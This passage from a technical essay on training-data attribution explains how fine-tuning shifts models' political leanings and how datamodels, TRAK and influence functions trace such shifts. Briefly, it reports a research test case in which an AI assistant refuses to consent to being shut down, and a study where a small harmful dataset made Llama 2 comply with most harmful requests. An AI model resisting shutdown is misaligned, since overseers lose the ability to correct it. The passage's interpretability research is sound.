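Their most alarming finding is that the trained models gave more extreme answers than the original. They wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right answers and 85 to elicit hard-left ones, and a judge scored how extreme each reply was, from 0 to 1. On the hard-right prompts, the original model scored 0.09, the right-leaning economics model 0.28, and the country-music model 0.65. On the hard-left prompts, the original scored 0.11 and the left-leaning economics model 0.37. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the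 left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power usually takes at least a credible threat of violence.

These scores are weaker evidence of ideology than they look. The balanced economics model also reached 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, and the right-leaning model scored slightly higher on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones. The judge graded how firmly a reply resisted the prompt, and fine-tuning on almost any set of direct, confident answers might weaken that resistance. When the hard-right test was repeated with more replies per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the balanced economics model and 0.14 for the original. So ideology seems to account for some of the rise, but perhaps less than half.

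The whole study used one training run per dataset, so its margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for variation between random seeds. Researchers outside OpenAI also don't have GPT-4.1's weights, so they can use gradient-based methods only on the Gemma version, where the shifts are smaller and the measures disagree.

### Southern teams and coastal teams

A narrow dataset can also shift a model's politics in an unexpected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used the simplest data of any of these studies. Each example is a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team name. One dataset has 99 teams from the American South and the other has 98 from coastal states. Terry predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would become more conservative when trained on the Southern teams and more liberal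 when trained on the coastal ones.

Both fine-tuned versions changed in much the same way, with no clear tilt to either political side. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, and its support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 5. The fine-tuned versions occasionally answered 1 on gay marriage and often answered 0 on ICE. They also expressed more support for both gun rights and abortion than the original did.

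Terry offers two explanations. The original model normally denies having opinions, but every training example states one bluntly, so the trained models may simply have learned to voice opinions. Or the training may have damaged them. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain the rating of 1 on gay marriage, one reply was that it should have been a 9, and others were gibberish.

The coastal model changed in the same way as the Southern model without any Southern teams in its training data, so those teams don't explain the change. Both datasets contain blunt answers to a question about preferences, and this probably had more effect than the differences between them. An auditor who had only the Southern model could easily have attributed its new support for gun rights to the many teams from Alabama and Texas in its training data.

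Country music may have carried a political identity when Southern football didn't because the music answers are more varied and reveal more about the person giving them. But the two studies also used different models, training settings and tests, and Terry asked only nine questions, each in one wording, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

### What correlations across a corpus leave open

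All of these experiments start from a model that already has political leanings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* looked for their source in the training data of three open model families, sampling documents from six datasets and using two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.66 to 1 in OLMo 3's mid-training data and by 6.29 to 1 in its supervised fine-tuning data. The true imbalance may be larger, since the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Most documents were neutral. Of about 145,000 in the fine-tuning data, only 3,289 leaned left and 523 leaned right.

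The researchers then compared data and models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, the stance of a dataset is

(*supporting* − *opposing*) / (*supporting* + *opposing*)

where the terms count the documents on each side. The stance of a model comes from its agreement with 239 policy statements. Across the eight issues, the two stances had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3 the correlation was already above 0.9 before any fine-tuning, and it rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The direction of the lean was there in the base model too.

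It is tempting to conclude that the left-leaning documents made the models lean left, and they may well have done. The correlation can't establish it, however, and the researchers themselves call the link associative. Each correlation rests on eight points. More seriously, the pretraining datasets resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Take Falcon 2, whose stances correlate at 0.88 with those of its own training data. If another dataset correlates at 0.96 with that data, then arithmetic alone forces its correlation with Falcon 2 to be at least

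0.88 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.71

even if Falcon 2 never trained on a word of it. A measure that can give such a high score to the wrong dataset is no guide to the right document.

The method counts each document only as for or against a policy, so a thoughtful essay and a throwaway comment weigh the same. A document with no stance on the eight issues has no weight. The method would therefore give no weight to the country-music answers or to the coding problems that brought out a liberal lean in Rosser and Lee's experiment.

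### Three cases for an attribution method

Suppose the company's model has moved to the right, and the company runs an attribution method over its 50,000 examples. The results the method should give depend on which of three things happened.

The examples may be openly political, like the Truth Social posts. A useful method should rank them near the top, but a keyword search might too, so a high ranking is only weak evidence that the method works. It is harder to tell which way an example shifts the model. A rejected left-wing answer can push the model to the right, and so can a centrist answer if the model starts on the left.

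In the second case, the examples only imply an identity, as the finance advice and the country-music answers do. The method then has to connect an answer about corporate bonds with a reply about prison sentences, although the two share almost no vocabulary. It also has to score that answer differently from a very similar left-leaning answer to the same question. And it has to avoid attributing the shift to a feature that only seems relevant, such as the Southern teams. Researchers could test all this with the mixture of 200 right-leaning economics answers and 200 generic ones, by checking whether the method ranks the economics answers highest when the target is the model's views on criminal justice.

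Finally, the model may have had the leaning before fine-tuning, so that almost any assistant-style data would have brought it out. In that case, no supplier's answers would be especially to blame. A ranking can't show this, because it always has a top hundred, even when those hundred matter no more than any others. Rosser and Lee ran into this kind of problem when they tried to filter out a liberal lean. To recognise this case, the company needs scores with a meaningful zero and an estimate of their noise, so that it can tell when no group of its examples stands out. It would then have to look for the cause in the pretraining data, which it probably doesn't have.

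## Datamodels and retraining on subsets

The company can retrain the model several times with a group of examples and several times without it. An average difference of zero then means the group had no measured effect, and the variation between repeated runs shows how much noise to expect. Methods that need less compute estimate the results of such runs, so researchers check the estimates against models they have actually retrained.

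Leaving out one example at a time is inefficient because each training run tests only one example. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues instead trained each model on a random subset of the data, so every run gave some information about every example.

### Building a datamodel

To build a datamodel, the company would draw many random subsets of its 50,000 examples, each containing perhaps half of them. It would fine-tune the same starting model on each subset and record each new model's lean score. It would then fit a formula that predicts the score from which examples were present:

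predicted lean = *θ*₀ + *θ*₁*m*₁ + *θ*₂*m*₂ + … + *θₙmₙ*

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if example *i* was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The formula does not use the text of the examples. The coefficient *θᵢ* is the attribution score of example *i*, and a positive score means models trained on the example tended to be further right.

The same method works on groups of examples. Suppose the company sorts its data into four groups: economics answers, finance advice, coding answers and general chat. These have only 16 possible subsets, so the company can pick eight balanced ones instead of drawing subsets at random. The lean scores below are invented, run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and contain no random variation.

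| Groups in the training data | Lean score |
|---|---|
| Economics | 0.04 |
| Finance | 0.00 |
| Coding | −0.26 |
| Chat | −0.18 |
| Economics, finance, coding | 0.02 |
| Economics, finance, chat | 0.10 |
| Economics, coding, chat | 0.00 |
| Finance, coding, chat | −0.04 |

In this balanced design, a group's coefficient is the average score of the four runs that include it minus the average score of the four that don't. For economics, that is 0.04 − (−0.12) = 0.16. The coefficients for finance, chat and coding are 0.12, 0.02 and −0.06, and *θ*₀ is −0.16. The datamodel therefore predicts a lean of 0.08 for a model trained on all four groups.

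Suppose that model's real score is 0.04. The datamodel predicts that removing economics would lower the score by 0.16, but the last row of the table shows a score of −0.04 without economics, a drop of only 0.08. The prediction is off because economics and finance overlap. Economics adds 0.24 when finance is absent and 0.08 when finance is present, and the coefficient is the average of the two. If the company removes both groups, the datamodel predicts a drop of 0.28. That would be exactly right if a model trained on coding and chat alone scored −0.24, as it does under the rule behind these numbers.

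Ilyas and colleagues did this with single examples on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the images. Training each one took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so all of them took about 59 days of processor time. If each run took an hour, as the company's does, 300,000 runs would take 34 years on one machine.

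Even that many runs are not enough without assuming that only a few examples matter for each prediction. Ilyas and colleagues fitted the coefficients with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Regression without the penalty predicted worse with 300,000 models than LASSO did with 10,000. A model's prediction for a photograph of a particular kind of boat may well depend on a few similar photographs. But a political leaning could come from thousands of answers that each contribute a little, and the penalty could then set many of their coefficients to zero, hiding much of the cause.

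Datamodels worked very well on image classifiers. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, chosen in several ways, and the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. They also used datamodels to find small sets of training images that the classifiers depended on. For a fifth of the test images, removing about 40 training images was enough to cause a wrong answer, while the best alternative method needed more than 600.

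### The linear datamodeling score

Most attribution methods give each example a score without training thousands of models. To test such scores, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The tester draws random subsets *S*₁ to *Sₘ*, trains models on them and records the target *f*(*Sⱼ*) for each. The method's prediction *g*(*Sⱼ*) is the sum of its scores *τᵢ* for the examples in that subset. Then

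LDS = *ρ*( [*f*(*S*₁), …, *f*(*Sₘ*)], [*g*(*S*₁), …, *g*(*Sₘ*)] ), where *g*(*S*) = Σ *τᵢ* over the examples *i* in *S*

and *ρ* is the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full data, and averaged five models per subset to reduce noise.

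The LDS is easier to interpret as a guide to deletion. Suppose the company has many possible deletions and wants the one that moves its model furthest left. If predicted and real effects jointly follow a bell curve, the LDS translates roughly as follows.

| LDS | Chance of ranking two deletions correctly | Gain from the top-ranked deletion, compared with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 10% |
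| 0.4 | 64% | 42% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 95% |

The last column measures the gain over an average deletion. At 0.1, the company would do little better than chance when choosing between two deletions, though choosing the best of many would still help slightly. At 0.4, it would usually choose a useful deletion but miss more than half of the possible improvement. At 0.95, it could nearly replace retraining with prediction, at least for deletions like those in the test.

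Published scores cover this whole range. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked four methods against 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which computes derivatives through the entire training run, scored 0.983. SOURCE, an approximation that uses a few checkpoints, scored 0.387. EK-FAC, an influence-function method, scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients to save space, scored 0.184. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports 0.11 for its method on an even smaller language model, after a wide search for good settings.

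A method with a high LDS in the tests above could do worse on political leaning, because those tests used the loss on ordinary text as the target. LDS also checks only the order of the predictions, not their size. *MAGIC* had to rescale TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions to fit them on the same graph as the real results, because the predictions were so far from the right scale. The company can't use such predictions to tell whether deleting a group would shift its model by 0.2 or by 0.002.

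### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approximate a datamodel with far fewer training runs. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression, which is a much simpler model. Statisticians already have a good formula for how leaving out one example affects a logistic regression.

To make this substitution, TRAK assumes that small changes in the weights change the model's output in proportion, as the gradient indicates. Each training example then behaves like a row of data in a logistic regression, with its gradient as the list of input values. A gradient has one number per weight, which can mean billions, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers. This random projection roughly preserves how well any two gradients agree. The scores for all the examples are then

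*τ* = *φ*ᵀ(*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹*Φ*ᵀ*Q*

where *φ* is the compressed gradient of the target and *Φ* stacks the compressed gradients of the training examples. An example scores highly if its gradient agrees with the target's. The term (*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many examples share, such as a common answer format. *Q* is one minus the probability the model gives to each example's correct answer, so examples that the model has already learned well count for less.

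TRAK averages these quantities over several models, each trained on a different random subset. Averaging reduces the noise from random seeds, and using different subsets helps with redundant examples, because some models will have been trained on fewer copies of the same example. Finally, TRAK shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. The company could use the gradient of its contrastive target as *φ*.

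Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, matched the accuracy of datamodels with over 100 times less computation across the image and text classifiers they tested. On CIFAR-10, its linear datamodeling score rose only from 0.33 with five independently trained models to 0.36 with a hundred. TRAK's scores for individual examples agreed less closely with the datamodel's. Among examples with a non-zero datamodel coefficient, their rank correlation was 0.26, while the correlations for TracIn and influence functions were close to zero.

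These results may not carry over to the company's case. *MAGIC* tested the earlier methods on Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions and answers, and found that they predicted the effect of randomly deleting training examples no better than guessing. The test required predictions for one specific model, which is harder than predicting an average over seeds, but the company's question is also about one specific model.

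### When effects do not add up

Datamodels, TRAK and nearly all other attribution methods assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Calculating a group's effect exactly would require training on every combination of examples. Quirke and colleagues point out that this takes 2ⁿ training runs for *n* examples, which is 16 for the four groups above but an impossible number for 50,000 examples.

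Redundancy can make the assumption fail even when the LDS is perfect. In the earlier toy rule, *k* tax answers shift the model 20 × *k* / (*k* + 10) points to the right on a scale from −100 to 100. A random half of the data will usually contain between 470 and 530 of the thousand tax answers. Over that range the curve is almost straight, and each extra answer adds about 0.0008 points. A datamodel fitted to random halves would therefore predict that removing all thousand lowers the lean by about 0.8 points, when the real drop is 19.8. Without noise, its LDS would still be 1, because adding tax answers always moves the model further right.

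Smaller subsets help here. A subset with a tenth of the data contains about 100 tax answers, so each extra one adds about 0.017 points, and the predicted total rises to 16.5. Ilyas and colleagues built datamodels from subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the data, and found that each size predicted some kinds of removal better than others. *MAGIC* had the same limit in the opposite direction. It predicted the effect of deleting 1% of the data almost perfectly, but became less accurate as the deletions grew to 20%.

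A datamodel with one coefficient per supplier can also miss effects that cancel out. If supplier C sold the company equally strong left-wing and right-wing answers, C's coefficient would be zero, even though half of its answers push the model to the right. Separate coefficients for the two kinds of answer would reveal both effects, because some subsets would contain more of one kind than the other.

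When groups of training examples interact, the effect of one group depends on whether another is present, so no single coefficient can describe it. In the experiments by Graham and colleagues, right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1 20 points to the right on their own, but only 2 points when mixed with generic answers. Suppose the generic answers alone would not move the model at all. A datamodel fitted to all four combinations would then assign the economics answers an effect of 11 points to the right and the generic answers 9 points to the left. It would predict that removing the economics answers from the mixture moves the model 11 points to the left, but the real change would be 2. Interaction can also strengthen an effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data that does little on its own.

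The company can check for interaction by adding terms for pairs of groups, such as *θ*₁₂*m*₁*m*₂, to the formula. Four groups have six pairs and twelve groups have 66, which is manageable, but fifty thousand examples have about 1.25 billion pairs.

### Same data, different models

Random variation between runs limits even a perfect attribution method. *MAGIC* divides the average squared error of a prediction *g*(*S*) into two parts:

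average error = (*g*(*S*) − mean of *f*(*S*))² + variance of *f*(*S*)

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the random seed, and no training example's score can explain it.

In fine-tuned language models, this variation can be large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, in models trained with three seeds each. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, although the choice of pretrained model mattered far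 more than the seed. Neither study measured political leaning, so the company would have to measure how much its own lean score varies.

For single examples, the noise often hides the effect completely. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained image classifiers ten times with and ten times without each training image. They calculated p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the image had no effect. When they trained on 150 images of handwritten digits and varied only the order of the data, the average p-value was 0.025 for a simple network but 0.79 for a larger one fine-tuned with LoRA. Some images had consistent effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

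Attribution scores from a single seed can also contain noise that the method's own validation doesn't detect. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia advocacy affects models' values, used several training orders because an earlier pilot had shown this problem.

Averaging over seeds gives a clearer answer, but it can conceal something the company would want to know. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes three ways to compare the results of training with and without an example:

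- Mean influence is the change in the average result.
- Variance influence is the change in how widely the results spread.
- Wasserstein influence is, roughly, how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that every run ends with a lean of 0 when a set of ambiguous answers about policing is left out of the training data. When the answers are included, half the runs end at −0.2 and half at 0.2. The answers have a mean influence of zero but a Wasserstein influence of 0.2, and removing them would make the next model's lean predictable. The ordinary LDS would miss this because it tests only how well a method ranks mean influence.

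*Distributional Training Data Attribution* also defends attribution methods against the common criticism that their scores correlate poorly with real leave-one-out results. It calls leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a company that can't afford enough runs to average out the noise.

### The cost of certainty

The number of runs needed follows from a standard formula. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the lean score between seeds and *δ* the shift the company wants to detect. Comparing models with and without a group takes

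runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where an arm is one side of the comparison. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size *δ*. If *σ* is 0.03 and *δ* is 0.02, on the scale from −1 to 1, the result is 35.3, so the company needs 36 runs with the group and 36 without it. Halving the shift makes the cost four times as high. A shift of 0.08, like the effect of removing economics in the example above, would take only three or four runs per arm.

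Testing each of the 50,000 examples for a shift of 0.02 would take 36 runs on the full data and 36 more for each example left out. That is about 1.8 million runs, or 205 years at an hour each. At the 5% level, the company should expect around 2,500 false alarms even if no example has any effect. A typical example can't have an effect anywhere near 0.02, because 50,000 such effects in the same direction would add up to 1,000 on a scale 2 wide.

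*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) reports that scoring groups of training examples instead of single examples saves computation with similar accuracy. It argues that many practical uses, such as pruning a dataset, don't need finer detail. It does not establish how much accuracy is lost in general.

If the company divides its data by three suppliers and four topics, it gets twelve groups. Removing one group at a time would take 36 runs on the full data and 36 without each group, or nearly 20 days of computing. A balanced datamodel design needs only 72 runs, or three days, because each group is present in 36 runs and absent from 36, so every run helps test all twelve groups. Making the test stricter to allow for twelve comparisons raises the total to 124 runs, or about five days.

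The datamodel measures a group's average effect when about half of the other data is missing. The effect can be very different in the full dataset because examples may be redundant or interact with each other. The company should therefore check a suspicious group's effect by training on the full dataset with and without that group.

The groups should match something the company can act on. Grouping by supplier can inform contract decisions, and grouping by topic can guide data cleaning. Grouping by delivery batch may show whether a change in the writing instructions caused the shift. If one group stands out, the company can divide it further and repeat the test. Suppose 4,000 finance answers from supplier B shift the lean by 0.08, and each contributes equally. If the company split them into four equal parts, each would shift the lean by 0.02, which 36 runs per arm could still detect. With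 forty parts, each shift would be 0.002, and detecting it would take more than 3,500 runs per arm.

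## Influence functions

Retraining takes too much computation once the company wants to test small groups or single examples. Influence functions avoid retraining. The method calculates how the model would change if an example counted very slightly more in training, and assumes that removing the example would have the opposite effect. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

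### Deriving the formula

Training searches for the weights *θ* that minimize the average loss over all *N* examples. At that minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero because no small change in the weights would lower the loss.

Now suppose one example *z* gets a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises

average loss + *ε* × loss on *z*

The old weights are no longer the best ones, because a small move that lowers the loss on *z* now pays off. But the further the weights move, the more the average loss rises, and the new minimum is where the two effects balance. How far away that is depends on the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. If the weights move by a small amount Δ*θ*, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about *H*Δ*θ*. At the new minimum, this has to cancel the gradient that comes from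 *z*:

*H*Δ*θ* + *ε*∇*L*(*z*) = 0, and therefore Δ*θ* = −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.

The company wants to know about its target *f*, such as the contrast between right-wing and left-wing answers. By the chain rule, a small move in the weights changes *f* by the gradient of *f* times that move. Dividing by *ε* gives the influence of *z*:

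*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the model worse at predicting *z*. *H*⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. ∇*f* gives the effect of that change on the model's politics. The minus sign is there because training on *z* moves the weights against the gradient, which makes the model better at predicting *z*.

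With the contrastive target, a positive influence means that giving *z* more weight moves the model to the right. *Under the Influence* instead uses the loss on an answer as the target and drops the minus sign, so a positive score there means that the example made the answer more likely. An auditor who confused the two conventions could blame the examples that counteracted the shift.

Removing an example amounts to setting *ε* to −1/*N*, so its leave-one-out effect is roughly *I*(*z*)/*N*. With 50,000 examples, an influence of 2 corresponds to a leave-one-out effect of 0.00004.

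### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The curvature of its loss is 4 along the first weight and 0.25 along the second, and there is no interaction between them. Raising either weight by a small amount raises the target by the same amount, so the target's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −0.5). Inverting the curvatures gives 1/4 and 4, and the influences are

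*I*(A) = −(1 × 1/4 × −2) = 0.5

*I*(B) = −(1 × 4 × −0.5) = 2

Without the Hessian, the formula would just multiply the gradients, which would reverse the ranking by giving A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5.

A pushes four times as hard as B, but on a weight that the rest of the data holds in place. B pushes on a second weight that little else in the data depends on, so its weaker push moves that weight further. In the company's case, the first weight might control the answer format that all 50,000 examples share, and the second might control the model's view of taxes.

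Dividing by the curvature causes trouble where the loss is almost flat, because a curvature near zero produces an enormous influence. Large models have many such directions. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a number *λ* to the curvature in every direction before inverting. In the two-weight model it has this effect:

| Damping *λ* | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
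| 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

With strong damping, the curvature has little effect and A ranks first again. So the choice of damping can determine which of two examples ranks as more influential. It also affects results on real models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, tried damping values from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ on a model with 560 million weights. At the largest value, their influence functions did little better than a plain comparison of gradients. An auditor should therefore repeat the scoring with several damping values and distrust the rank of any example that moves when the damping changes.

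### Making the Hessian manageable

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices. One matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For example, a layer in the medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights. The exact block of the Hessian for those weights would have 17.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17.8 million in total.

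EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate by measuring the curvature separately along each of the main directions K-FAC finds, which takes another pass over the data. Both methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a closely related matrix whose curvature is never negative.

The company can also save work by computing the product of the target's gradient and the inverse Hessian once, since it is the same for every training example, and then multiplying it by each of the 50,000 gradients. Getting those gradients takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. If the company wants to ask about taxes today and policing next month, it also has to store the gradients. At two bytes per number, 50,000 gradients of a billion numbers each would fill 100 terabytes. *Under the Influence* compresses the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection,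 the technique that TRAK uses. For a model with 100 such matrices, the company would then need about 41 gigabytes.

Each shortcut loses some accuracy. On a tiny language model, Bao and colleagues compared several shortcuts with a slower, more exact calculation of the same formula. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from the slower calculation, and scores from a plain comparison of gradients had 0.22. Different ways of applying the same approximation can also disagree. *Under the Influence* scored 16 test pairs for each of four grammatical patterns twice, once with compressed gradients and once with an uncompressed method that processes the targets in batches. The rank correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, although the top ten examples were about equally relevant either way. An auditor who reports only that they used EK-FAC has therefore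 not fully described their method.

EK-FAC made influence functions usable on large language models. Before 2023, the largest models they had been tried on were image models with 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion. In one test case, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the assistant's answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another highly ranked passage described a man close to death in the desert.

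This is encouraging for anyone tracing a leaning, because answers about country music and opinions on prison sentences share hardly any words. It also suggests that results from a small model may mostly be matches in wording. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages, so the top hundred would cover only part of the cause.

They searched only a fraction of the training data and analysed models before fine-tuning. They also did not retrain any models, so the passage about Hal is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested.

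### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of its loss, where the average gradient is zero. Fine-tuning usually stops well before that, partly to save money and partly to prevent the model from memorising its data, so the formula no longer describes how the minimum moves.

The derivation also requires that minimum to be unique. Large models have many settings of the weights with equally low loss, and which one a run approaches varies with the random seed. Influence functions can only describe small changes around the model's current weights, so the company can't use them to find out whether training without supplier B's data would have led to very different weights.

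Grosse and colleagues deal with these two problems by estimating a different quantity. Their scores estimate how the existing model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit one example, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or moving its weights far. This quantity is defined even for a half-trained model, and EK-FAC estimates it fairly well. But the company wants to know about a model trained without the example, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how closely their scores match the effect of leaving it out.

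The last assumption is that the change is tiny. It is reasonable for one example in 50,000 but not for a whole group, because removing a group also removes its share of the loss's curvature. If the thousand tax answers account for four-fifths of the curvature in the direction that controls the model's view of taxes, removing them leaves only a fifth, so the weights move five times as far as the sum of the influences predicts. This helps explain why Koh and colleagues found that such sums were mostly too small.

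None of this proves that influence functions are useless, since a formula can rest on false assumptions and still rank examples well. Tests are needed to determine whether influence functions do so.

### Harmful answers in a small dataset

Influence functions did badly in an early test on large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on 20 answers to harmful requests mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. The harmful answers clearly changed the model's behavior. After training on them and 230 harmless answers, the model complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless data alone.

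They then used three influence methods to estimate which training example had contributed most to each harmful reply. For comparison, they ranked the examples by representation similarity, meaning how closely the model's internal activity on a training example resembles its activity on the reply. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was one of the 20 harmful ones.

| Harmful share of the data | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
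|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |

The influence methods found harmful examples less often than random selection would have, since 8% of the examples were harmful. For a reply about insider trading, one method ranked an answer about recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Results this far below chance suggest a systematic error. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have topped every list. Later methods reduce this problem by scaling all gradients to the same length.

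On a second model, Mistral 7B, the influence methods found a harmful example 10–21% of the time at the same share, while representation similarity found one 96% of the time. Representation similarity was less accurate further down the list. Only 16% of its top 20 examples were harmful for Mistral, and 51% for Llama 2.

Li and colleagues offer several explanations, two of which are weaker than they look. They argue that damping cancels the Hessian in models fine-tuned with LoRA, because the Hessian is close to zero in most directions. But the proof holds only if the damping is large compared with the curvature, and the curvature can still be large in the few directions in which the training examples move the weights. They also point out that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, although only one of them changed the model's behaviour, and conclude that changes in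 the weights are a poor guide to behaviour. Equal distances don't establish this, because the influence formula also depends on the direction of the move.

The result still matters to the company because the thousand tax answers would be only 2% of its data, a smaller share than the one at which these methods failed. However, Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and they assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential ones without removing them one by one to check. Their winning method also had the advantage that harmful requests resemble each other. It might lose that advantage with politics, since a country-music answer and a reply about crime may not be similar.

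### Grammar and facts

*Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, has a more careful design. It compares a model trained on the full data with one trained on the same data minus every sentence the researchers could find with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern. If only the first model prefers the correct sentence in a test pair, the removed sentences probably taught it that preference. The paper then checks whether the influence scores point to those sentences.

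The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each test pair, every method ranked a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The last three columns of the table show the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property, for the model trained on the most data.

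| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with full → filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% → 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% → 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
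| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% → 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods on every pattern, so the curvature was worth computing here. The researchers left out EK-FAC's extra correction because it barely changed the rankings. The amount of training data made little difference, except that the methods found the "himself" sentences more easily in models trained on less data. Keyword search with BM25 got a perfect score on the "himself" pattern, did about as well as K-FAC on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two.

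Many of the misses were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" teaches the model that "boy" goes with masculine words, even though it doesn't contain "himself". An auditor may therefore have to accept examples that support a leaning indirectly. This is risky because almost any example can look like indirect support once a method has flagged it.

Facts were harder. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Yet the share of facts that the models knew fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. For the facts that disappeared, at most 35% of the top ten sentences on the first corpus and 26% on Wikipedia mentioned both halves. That is much better than chance, since all the sentences removed for all the facts made up about 1% of either corpus. TrackStar did slightly better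 than K-FAC here. On Wikipedia, two-thirds of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranked high because scaling all gradients to the same length favors short texts. One-line answers in the company's data could rank high for the same reason.

The design would be even harder to apply to a political leaning. It works only if a filter can separate the examples that have the property from those that don't, and a filter for political content would have missed many of the country-music answers. The design also assumes that individual examples have the property, but a leaning can depend on what else is in the data.

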